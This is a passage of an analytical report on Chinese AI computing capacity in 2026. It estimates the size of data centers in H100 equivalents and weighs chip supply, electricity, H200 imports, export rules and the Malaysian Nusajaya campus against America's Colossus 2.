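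Some accounts of Wuhu describe a much larger development. Tech Edition's *China builds rival to US Project Stargate* describes a 760-acre "data island" on former rice fields, where Huawei and China's three big telecoms operators are building, but it still describes the project as far smaller than Stargate. Chang and Li, in *China turns farmland into AI powerhouse to rival Stargate*, report that the development is meant to serve Shanghai and other large cities in the Yangtze delta. Epoch AI would normally count the four companies' data centers as separate sites, so figures for the whole development do not apply to Huawei's campus alone.

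### Sites described in gigawatts

The largest Chinese site reported to be in use was built by Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed person, that Z.ai had finished building a 1 GW data center and had switched on part of it. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the story, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (2026), the site uses only Chinese chips, and the person did not give its location, cost or construction start date.

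A gigawatt running at full capacity would make this by far the largest site in China. If the figure is for facility power, IT power would be about 714 MW. With 910Cs and Horinger's rate of computing per megawatt:

714 MW × 476 H100e per MW ≈ 340,000 H100e

340,000 H100e ÷ 0.76 ≈ 447,000 chips

That is about half of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March. Z.ai is very unlikely to have obtained so many, because Huawei also supplies its own cloud business and hundreds of other customers.

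Z.ai's installed capacity appears to be much smaller. Bloomberg's source said the company had built or was operating several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, according to iFeng's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), but did not say they were all at this site. CFi.CN's *Z.AI建成1吉瓦数据中心仅用国产芯片 股价涨37%* (2026) puts at least 10,000 chips there, which may be a loose retelling of the same statement. If they are 910Cs, 10,000 chips would equal 7,600 H100e and use about 15 MW, or 2% of the IT power of a gigawatt site. Five such clusters would have less than half of Horinger's capacity.

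It is unclear whether the buildings are finished. The wording of Wallstreetcn's *智谱股价一度涨19%，落地1GW级算力数据中心建设*, which cites Yicai, could mean that construction had only begun. Ten days after its first report, Bloomberg described Z.ai as still building a 1 GW project. According to the same Bloomberg article, as retold in iFeng's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), a 1 GW data center would be far larger than any that a Chinese company had in operation. Z.ai's shares rose 37% in a day on the news.

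That article was mainly about DeepSeek's plan to add 1 GW in Ulanqab. DeepSeek intends to build some of this itself and lease the rest from other companies, so the gigawatt may not all be on one site. The 160,000 Ascend 950DTs it reportedly plans to install would account for only part of the power. At 1.8 kW each, the rate expected at Horinger, they would need:

160,000 × 1.8 kW ≈ 290 MW of IT power, or about 400 MW of facility power

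DeepSeek would need many more than 160,000 chips to fill a gigawatt. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) gives that number as a minimum, but 160,000 chips would only match what Horinger has today.

DeepSeek probably has some capacity in Ulanqab already. In April 2026 it advertised jobs there for a data center delivery manager and an operations engineer, the first time it had openly recruited staff to run computing infrastructure on site. Huxiu infers that DeepSeek has been renting other companies' data halls. Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips, but he did not say where they were. By his comparison, the Huawei chips amount to about 10,000 H100e. Cunningham estimates they would use about 23 MW if they were 910Cs in supernodes.

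Envision, a Chinese green technology company, opened its Galaxy Campus, also in Ulanqab, on 6 August 2026. A photo caption in Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) called it the world's largest single AI computing facility. Envision says the campus can produce more tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, than any other AI data center. Token output depends heavily on which model is running, so it can't be converted into H100e.

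The 2 GW reported for the campus is its planned total. By August, Envision had finished a building of 120,000 square metres, according to China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026), which attributes the "world's largest" description to the company. The building is about 30% bigger than the warehouse at Colossus 2, and Envision may be right if it means floor space. But Cottier and Bye searched China's major hubs three months later and did not include the campus among the sites likely to match Horinger. They may not have examined it closely, or it may have had few AI chips at the time.

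Even the finished campus might not match the American sites of 2026. If the 2 GW figure refers to facility power and Envision fills the campus with 910Cs, it would have about 680,000 H100 equivalents, less than half of what Colossus 2 has now.

### Clusters described in chips

Gizmochina reported in August 2025 that Huawei's cloud division had a 160,000-card cluster at Gui'an, in the southwestern province of Guizhou. The cluster reportedly consisted of 432 supernodes and had run for more than two years without a major incident. At 0.76 H100e per chip, such a cluster would have about 126,000 H100e and rival Bayin.

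The arithmetic is right, since 432 supernodes of 384 chips make about 166,000 chips, but a cluster of these supernodes could not have run for two years. Huawei had launched the 384-chip supernode only five months before the article, and one month after the article, it had installed just over 300 across all its customers. The figure of 432 is probably the largest number of supernodes that the design can connect, and the two years without incident may refer to an older cluster at Gui'an.

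Meituan's cluster is much more believable. Meituan, best known for food delivery, said in June 2026 that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham tested this by working out how much computation the model needed. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, but uses an average of only 48 billion of them for each token. Meituan trained it on over 35 trillion tokens, and a standard approximation allows six operations per active parameter for each token:

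6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Meituan also disclosed that its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. That rules out the Ascend 910C, with 128 GB, and suggests the older 910B, with 64 GB, or a similar chip. Cunningham assumed that the chips would achieve 30% of their peak speed, as Huawei reported for one of its training runs, and allowed for time lost to failures. Under these assumptions, 50,000 chips would finish training in about 33 days, a reasonable length for a training run.

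The cluster is still small by American standards. Epoch AI rates the 910B at about a third of an H100, so 50,000 of them would amount to about 17,000 H100e, a sixth of Colossus 1's capacity in September 2024. However, Meituan's account describes chips that worked together on a single job, which the satellite estimates cannot establish.

No complete version of Sugon's Dawning 8000, the 100,000-chip exhibit that China Daily described, is known to have been installed. Even if each chip were as fast as a 910C, a complete machine would have 76,000 H100e, slightly less than Horinger. If each were as fast as a 910B, it would have about 33,000.

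The plans for Xinjiang, in China's far west, involve faster chips that Chinese companies were not supposed to have. In 2025 Bloomberg examined investment documents and tenders for 39 data centers in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai that were to use more than 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that about 80,500 of the chips were for one state-owned site in Yiwu County. That site would have about 80,500 H100e, almost exactly the same as Horinger.

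Nobody has shown that the chips arrived. Two senior Biden administration officials thought China had about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips in total, less than a third of what Yiwu alone would need. People familiar with American investigations doubted that any smuggling network could deliver more than 100,000. Nvidia argued that building large data centers with unofficial chips was risky and impractical because the company would not provide support.

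Some of the construction was real. Builders had put up a solar power tower in Yiwu, and the Chinese government said that another data center in Xinjiang already had 24,000 petaFLOPS of computing power, or about 12,000 H100e. The operators could have changed their plans and bought H20s, which were legal for much of this period. Replacing the chips planned for Yiwu with the same number of H20s would give the site only about 12,000 H100e.

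### The largest known sites and what might be missing

Only the first four sites in this table have estimates based on satellite images. The other figures come from companies, planning documents or unnamed sources, and are converted into H100e where possible.

| Site or cluster | Operating in late November 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | 123,000 H100e, 221 MW (42,000 H100e if the chips are H20s) | 388,000 H100e, 700 MW by September 2027 |
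| Huawei Wuhu | about the same H100e as Horinger or slightly more | no figure |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 H100e, 170 MW | 141,000 H100e, 351 MW by February 2028 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 32,000 H100e, 169 MW | no further growth projected |
| Meituan's training cluster | about 17,000 H100e | no figure |
| Z.ai's data center | possibly about 8,000 H100e or more | 1 GW, about 340,000 H100e with 910Cs |
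| Envision Galaxy, Ulanqab | open, H100e unknown | 2 GW, about 680,000 H100e with 910Cs |
| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | new data center not yet open | 1 GW, with at least 81,000 H100e |
| Yiwu, Xinjiang | unknown | 80,500 H100e |
| Sugon Dawning 8000 | no known full installation | 76,000 H100e if each card equals a 910C |

A Chinese site could be larger than Bayin without appearing in any public record. For example, the Chinese government has not designated Xinjiang as a national computing hub, so a search focused on the main hubs could miss a site there. The location of Z.ai's data center is unknown. The public evidence is so thin that ChinaTalk hoped the American government secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's computing power.

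The supply of chips limits how large a hidden site could be. A Chinese company would need about 1.9 million 910Cs to match Colossus 2, nearly twice as many as Epoch AI thinks Huawei will have made by the end of 2026. A hidden site twice as large as Bayin is harder to rule out. It would need about 324,000 chips, nearly a third of all the 910Cs made, and about 440 MW of IT power. The owner would have to conceal the chip order as well as several large buildings covered in cooling equipment.

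Imported chips make the limit less certain. Published sales figures don't include smuggled chips, and since January 2026 the United States has considered licences for H200s case by case. A site with 250,000 H200s would need about 350 MW of IT power at Colossus 1's power use per chip, roughly twice what Horinger has. Such a site would be easier to overlook than one of the same capacity filled with Huawei chips, but the buyer would need ten times as many restricted chips as the Biden officials thought China had.

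A more ordinary possibility is that a known site has grown since it was last photographed. Zhangbei's latest image in Epoch AI's records is almost a year old, and Bayin's is from May. If two more average-sized buildings containing 910Cs have opened at Bayin since then, the campus already has nearly 230,000 H100e.

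## Whether chips or electricity held Chinese sites back

In late November 2026, Colossus 2 had about 12 times the computing capacity of VNET's Bayin campus, the largest Chinese site in Epoch AI's records. It had 5.6 times as much IT power and got 2.1 times as much computing from each megawatt. Bayin got less computing from each megawatt because its chips were less efficient. The difference in power is harder to explain, because a shortage of either electricity or chips can keep a site small. Most of the evidence points to chips, but American export controls were not the only cause of the shortage. By November the Chinese government was also holding back enough Nvidia chips to fill a site with almost five times Bayin's capacity.

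### Computing per megawatt

| Site | H100e | IT power | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | 1,184 |
| VNET Bayin | 123,000 | 221 MW | 557 |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 476 |
| Horinger's Building 6 alone (due in 2028) | 37,000 | 135 MW | 274 |

At the two Chinese sites' levels of computing capacity per watt, a gigawatt of IT power running Ascend 910Cs provides roughly half a million H100e. Matching Colossus 2 with these chips would take 2.6 to 3.1 GW, more than Microsoft plans for its Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

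If Bayin had as much power as Colossus 2, it would have about 694,000 H100e at its current computing capacity per watt, and the American lead would shrink from a factor of 12 to about 2. But using that power would take about 913,000 910Cs, slightly more than Huawei had sold to all its customers by the end of March 2026. Without those chips, more electricity would have done little for the site.

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares hypothetical data centers in the two countries, each with 400 MW of facility power. After cooling and ordinary servers, 312 MW remains for AI hardware. That is enough for 2,154 Nvidia racks, each with 72 GB200 processors, or for 520 of Huawei's 384-chip supernodes.

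American site: 2,154 × 72 × 2.5 ≈ 388,000 H100e

Chinese site: 520 × 384 × 0.76 ≈ 152,000 H100e

The American site has 2.6 times the peak computing power of the Chinese site. ChinaTalk estimates that the American site's advantage in training is only 1.9 times, because it assumes that chips sometimes wait for data from memory, and Huawei's supernode has high memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed. The estimate leaves out network delays between racks and any difference in software.

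Cheap electricity hardly changes the cost of a site. Over three years, electricity would cost about $350 million for the Chinese data center and just under $600 million for the American one. The saving would pay for about 30 supernodes at $8 million each, on top of the 520. Hardware costs far more than electricity, and at these prices a Chinese company pays about $27,000 per H100e, compared with about $14,000 for an American company.

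### Halls waiting for chips

Most of the evidence suggests that chips held back sites on the Chinese mainland more than electricity did. If electricity were the tighter limit, Chinese companies should have chips in storage and finished buildings without power. Both have happened in the United States, at Microsoft and at Meta's Prometheus site. But Alibaba's substation at Zhangbei had a grid connection in September 2025, about three months before half of the site's buildings had all their chillers. One of Huawei's buildings at Horinger stood nearly complete for over a year before it opened, and about a quarter of the server racks in the district were reportedly not in use. ChinaTalk describes many Chinese data centers as idle and attributes a 25% cut in Tencent's capital spending to a lack of chips.

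Empty halls could also reflect weak demand, which ChinaTalk gives as a second reason for them, so prices are better evidence of a chip shortage. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that at the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight Nvidia H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ChinaTalk had assumed half the October 2026 price for a comparable server. Sellers could hardly charge this much if their customers lacked the electricity to run the servers.

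### Why the newer Ascend counts for less

Huawei's newest training chip, the Ascend 950DT, counts for fewer H100e than the 910C it follows, partly because of how Epoch AI does the conversion. For most chips it compares 8-bit speeds, but for the 910C, which lacks 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, it compares 16-bit speeds instead. In trillions of operations per second:

Ascend 910C: 752 ÷ 989 ≈ 0.76 H100e (16-bit)

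Ascend 950DT: 1,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.51 H100e (8-bit)

This comparison favors the older chip, the 910C, because an H100 runs twice as fast when a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit floating-point numbers, and a 910C does not. For a job in the 8-bit format, a 910C would be worth at most 0.38 H100e, and the 950DT would be about a third faster than the 910C. Horinger would have about 41,000 H100e for such a job, instead of 81,000.

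The newer chip, the 950DT, also has less silicon. It contains two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C contains two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller to get more working ones from each wafer. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, but Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, whose production process is less mature. One defect can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often. In Epoch AI's example, a process in which 70% of small phone chips work would produce working dies of 800 square millimetres only 12% of the time. At the same defect rate, about 35% of the 950DT's dies would work, compared with 18% of dies the size of the 910C's.

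The Council on Foreign Relations saw the drop in rated performance as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made nearly all of the earlier chips. Both are plausible, but Huawei also used some of the 950's smaller area to make the chip easier to program, so the drop isn't an exact measure of SMIC's difficulties.

SMIC is likely to remain behind TSMC. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Export controls keep SMIC from buying better lithography machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made ones until after 2030.

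### A shortage of memory

In 2026, memory limits Huawei's chip production more than dies do. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also nearly seven times as fast on average, so Huawei's total output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, about 25 times as much. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, its output is 6% of Nvidia's.

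Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce. That would put China's total output for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100e, three-quarters of the capacity of a single site, Colossus 2.

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, before American controls on its export took effect. Huawei has been drawing on that stockpile since. Epoch AI estimated how many chips each source of memory could support in 2026:

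| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign stockpile, plus memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for processing users' prompts, a task that needs less memory bandwidth than generating the answers. The 910Cs provide well over a third of the H100e, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile that most of them depend on to run out by the end of the year.

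The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls them highly speculative. The total is better supported, since The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

### Output to 2030

Chinese memory production is growing fast from a very low level. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, was starting about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI used those figures to compare Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make from Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone:

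| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power produced | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

Huawei's memory shortage would ease, but Nvidia's chips would improve so quickly that Huawei would close only part of the gap. In 2028 Huawei would make chips equivalent to about a million H100s, less computing power than Colossus 2 already has, while Nvidia would make the equivalent of nearly 100 million.

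Huawei may do better than this. The projection leaves out chips without high-bandwidth memory, which provide more than 40% of Huawei's H100e in 2026. Huawei's published plans don't include more chips of that kind, but it could change them. It could also smuggle memory. If it smuggled ten times as much as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it could make about 11 million H100e, but Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei in 2030 is 12 to 18 million H100e, at most 18% of Nvidia's projected output in 2028.

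In September 2026, Huawei announced a faster roadmap that aims for seven times the performance over two generations of Ascend chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, attribute part of the gain to better arithmetic in low-precision formats, so the gain in H100e, which is based on 8-bit speed, may be smaller. They still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, in both chip speed and total output.

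### What imported chips could have done

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. The Council on Foreign Relations warned about selling China three million of them in 2026, and imagined Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance getting 750,000 each. A company might put its whole share in one place, because it would probably use the chips mainly for training.

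That site would have six times Bayin's capacity and about half that of Colossus 2. It would need about 1 GW of IT power if it used power at the same rate as Colossus 1, which had similar chips. In this scenario, China's plentiful electricity and fast construction would have mattered a great deal.

One online forecast of China's chip purchases in 2026 was much lower, at the equivalent of about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 processors (90% interval: 150,000 to 600,000). At 2.5 H100e each, that is about 800,000 H100e (375,000 to 1.5 million). Legally imported H200s would provide about 60% of the total, or 480,000 chips, and chips that Huawei made in China about 25%, or 200,000 H100e. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends that Huawei had made illegally abroad. The forecaster noted that OpenAI's Abilene site alone would house about as much computing power as all of China acquired that year.

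Neither calculation allowed for how much the Chinese government would resist the imports.

### What happened to the H200s

By May 2026, the US government had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But on 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a very small quantity of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

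Beijing wanted Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. That month The Information reported that officials were offering companies permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. For inference, the officials wanted the companies to use Chinese chips first.

ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Many went to Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware).

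By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. They would need about 830 MW of IT power at Colossus 1's power use per chip. This is the clearest case of chips meant for Chinese companies sitting unused for lack of electricity, but they were in Hong Kong only because Beijing would not let them into the mainland, where power was easier to find.

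On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. Kress did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters story. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

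That revenue is hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips. ChinaTalk cites a price of $215,000 for a board of eight H200s, or about $27,000 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy only about 90,000. If Kessler was right in July, few chips can have arrived before the quarter began. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales elsewhere or not yet recorded them, or the 600,000 figure may be too high.

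Even fewer chips reached users on the mainland. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 chips, and small quantities arrived through intermediaries. If all ten approved companies received 10,000, the total would be 100,000, about a fifth of the H200s in the online forecast.

By contrast, Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for the year, 880,000 H100e, is more than four times what the forecast expected from the company's factories in China. The forecast's total may therefore be roughly right, or even somewhat low, although it was badly wrong about where the chips would come from. The market research firm TrendForce estimates that Chinese companies will hold nearly 80% of the country's market for AI server chips in 2026, Li reports for Yicai.

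Chinese companies were still trying to buy American chips in the autumn. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. These cards are weaker than the H200 and comply with the export rules. The American side could make the H200 harder to get, too. Some senators want Congress to review licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

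If Beijing had let in the whole Hong Kong stockpile, and one owner had installed it all at one site, the ratio between the largest American and Chinese sites would have fallen from 12 to about 2.5. But each company's licence covered only about 100,000 chips, and a site with that many would have been slightly smaller than Bayin.

### Why nobody gathered the 910Cs

The same problem applies to the chips China already had. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Together they had the computing power of about 690,000 H100s, nearly half of Colossus 2's capacity, but Horinger has only 11–12% of them.

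That share is not unusually small. Colossus 2's 1,475,000 H100e equal about 6% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone, and a smaller share of all the chips Nvidia has sold. American companies also spread their chips across sites, but they have so many that a small fraction is enough for a giant site. The comparison somewhat overstates how concentrated China's chips are, because Chinese companies also own many Nvidia chips and older Ascends. Horinger's share of everything they own is lower than 11%.

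The simplest reason the chips are scattered is that Huawei sells to many customers. The supernodes it had installed by September 2025 averaged about 15 per customer, or 4,400 H100e. In July 2025, Epoch AI described Chinese chips as divided among dozens of AI developers, in what state media called the "Hundred Model War". Baidu's chief executive had complained that the country had too many language models.

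Many of the buyers also have little need for a big cluster. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training, and Beijing's preference for Chinese chips in inference encourages this. Supernodes serving different users don't have to exchange results, so a company can put them in different cities and lose very little.

Large Ascend clusters have also worked poorly. In 2025, Epoch AI noted that Huawei's publicly disclosed training runs used only several thousand chips, and that bigger clusters had tended to waste much of their computing power. Clusters of more than 384 Ascend 910Cs depend on a slower network, and high defect rates made the chips harder to use in large numbers. These problems have become less severe, as shown by Meituan training a model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. But a company that had seen DeepSeek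 give up on training R2 with Ascends had good reason to start with small clusters.

Local governments may also have scattered chips by backing data centers in their own regions, but the evidence is thin. The best-documented example is the 39 data centers planned in Xinjiang and Qinghai, but about 70% of the chips in those plans were meant for a single site, and they were Nvidia chips that may never have arrived.

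The central government could in principle have overruled the buyers and put every 910C in one place. At Horinger's power use per chip, the chips would have needed about 1.4 GW of IT power, or 2 GW with cooling and other overheads. Huawei had reached 170 MW at Horinger after 34 months. A site more than eight times that size would have tested how quickly China can build and power a data center, a test that the chip shortage has so far made unnecessary.

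## Whether the largest single site is the right comparison

In late November 2026, Colossus 2 had 12 times the computing capacity of the largest known site in China. But Chinese companies also use large sites abroad. If the Nusajaya campus in Malaysia, whose main user is probably ByteDance, counts as Chinese, the ratio falls to about 2.5.

The largest site can be a poor guide to what any one developer can do, because several companies may share a site and one company may join several sites for a single training run. Chinese developers have also trained good models on clusters much smaller than Colossus 2. But measured by the computing power each developer can use, DeepSeek is probably further behind than a ratio of 12 suggests.

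### Chinese computing outside China

Chinese companies can lease data center space abroad or rent chips that someone else owns and runs. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, a SemiAnalysis article, expect China's big internet companies to lease nearly 4 GW abroad by 2029, twice as much as in 2026. That implies about 2 GW now, for all kinds of computing. This figure excludes the hundreds of thousands of AI chips that the companies rent from Western clouds.

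Renting chips became popular because the law restricted it less than buying them. Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries need a licence to buy advanced chips, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains, but until November 2026 they could generally use the same chips remotely without one. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials started mapping these rentals in August, after the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model.

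Nusajaya, in the Malaysian state of Johor, is the most important known case. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* lists 584,000 H100e and 473 MW of IT power there. The campus has nearly five times the computing capacity of VNET's Bayin campus with only about twice the power, because it apparently uses Nvidia H100s and B300s. Chinese companies that compute in Malaysia thus avoid the inefficient chips that limit sites in China.

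About half of that capacity is assumed. Six buildings with 282,000 H100e looked complete in January 2026. Four more were still unfinished in April, and Epoch AI assumed they would take three months to complete and another three months to reach full capacity, which gives an opening date of 2 October.

Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips, but the finances of DayOne, the Singapore company that runs the campus, suggest that ByteDance is the main user. DayOne's filing for a planned New York share sale shows that one customer, a technology company with a leading short-video platform, provided 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (郑, 2026) reports that The Information identified this customer as ByteDance. By September ByteDance had booked 838 MW from DayOne in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland, according to *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克* (杨, 2026). That is more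 than enough to fill Nusajaya, but neither the bookings nor the revenue share is for Nusajaya alone.

| What counts as the largest Chinese site | H100e | Ratio to Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin, in China | 123,000 | 12 |
| The six Nusajaya buildings that looked complete in January | 282,000 | 5.2 |
| 69% of Nusajaya, in line with DayOne's revenue | 404,000 | 3.7 |
| All of Nusajaya | 584,000 | 2.5 |

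The 69% could be too low, because Oracle, DayOne's second-largest customer with about 15% of revenue, may also rent some of its capacity to Chinese companies. But 杨 writes that ByteDance's bookings are for video and e-commerce, so much of Nusajaya may be used to recommend videos to TikTok users rather than to train language models.

American companies are also building in Malaysia, so not all sites there should be counted as Chinese. In *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows*, Lee (2026) expects Microsoft and Google to provide most of the next wave of AI capacity. Alibaba opened its sixth Malaysian data center in November, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026), and Tencent plans three zones in Johor, according to TechNode's *Tencent Cloud plans first Malaysian cloud region in Johor* (2026). The Alibaba and Tencent sites are cloud regions,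 which run ordinary websites and apps as well as AI.

Chinese companies may soon lose much of this capacity. The November rule on remote access applies to any data center that provides them with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's performance in these units is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number:

One H100: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

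12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100e

If Chinese companies use all of Nusajaya, it is about 770 times over the limit. Data centers that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. An exception for commercial recommender systems might cover some of what ByteDance does in Johor.

Chinese AI companies had been trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad before the rule came out (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026). Nvidia was already imposing a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers on its overseas cloud partners (Downing, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, 2026). It then told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments (Yicai Global, *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*,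 2026).

By early December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese alternatives, according to four people cited in the Reuters report *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, Mustaffa (2026) reports that one former manager of a Malaysian project thought up to half of the capacity that customers had signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". His reason was that operators had reserved electricity well ahead of demand, about half of it for Chinese clients.

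So there is a good case for counting Nusajaya as largely Chinese in December 2026, but perhaps not by the spring of 2027.

### What one developer can use

SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor have not published how they divide Colossus 2, and its clusters may not be networked together. The same caution applies in China, where Huawei rents out computing power from its own campuses and outsiders don't know whether the four open buildings at Bayin form one cluster.

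Comparing known clusters instead of sites may even widen the gap. Meituan's training cluster had about 17,000 H100e, a sixteenth of the first cluster at Colossus 2. Other Chinese companies may have larger clusters they haven't described.

Another approach is to add up all the computing capacity a developer can use across sites. Epoch AI names the users of many sites, so a rough total is possible. The table uses late November figures for the five largest American sites. For the others, it uses June figures that include the growth Epoch AI then expected by November.

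| Developer | Sites counted | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 2.2 million |
| Anthropic | 4, without its share of Colossus 2 | 1.8 million |
| Meta | 5 | 1.6 million |
| OpenAI | 2, without 3 sites it shares with Microsoft | 1.2 million |
| ByteDance | Bayin and all of Nusajaya | up to 0.7 million |

Google is the best example of why countries or companies shouldn't be ranked by their largest site. None of its sites is in the world's top five, and the biggest, in Pryor, Oklahoma, has about 310,000 H100 equivalents. Yet its 15 sites together have 50% more computing power than Colossus 2.

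On this count Google has about three times as much computing capacity as ByteDance, but the ByteDance figure could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that ByteDance uses every chip at both sites, and it leaves out everything else the company rents. The omitted capacity must be large, because Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of all data center capacity delivered in China, or nearly 5 GW, though much of that presumably runs ordinary servers.

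Smaller Chinese developers have much less compute. All of DeepSeek's reported Huawei and Nvidia chips total roughly 35,000 H100e, and Anthropic has about 50 times as much even without its share of Colossus 2. Comparing developers rather than largest sites therefore makes the gap look smaller for China's richest AI company but larger for DeepSeek, one of its best-known.

These totals overstate the computing power available for training, because the same chips also run experiments and answer users' requests. Companies rarely disclose the split. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has 345 million monthly users, so a large part of the company's AI capacity must go to serving them.

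### Training across several sites

A developer's total computing power matters more if the developer can use distant sites for one training run. The usual method is to put a complete copy of the model at each site. Each site processes different batches of text and computes an update to its copy. The sites then exchange and average these updates, so every copy is identical again before the next step.

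Distance slows training little when the sites exchange data only once per step. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre, and a step usually lasts seconds. But splitting a single copy of the model between the sites would be far too slow, because its chips have to exchange results many times within each step. Five milliseconds is about 2,400 times the delay Huawei claims for the links inside its supernode.

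Bandwidth is the larger expense. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, two sites training such a model would each have to send 3.2 terabytes, or 25.6 terabits, at every step. Suppose the chips calculate for 20 seconds between exchanges and then wait for the data:

| Speed of the link | Time to exchange | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 terabits per second | 2.6 seconds | 11% |
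| 1 terabit per second | 26 seconds | 56% |
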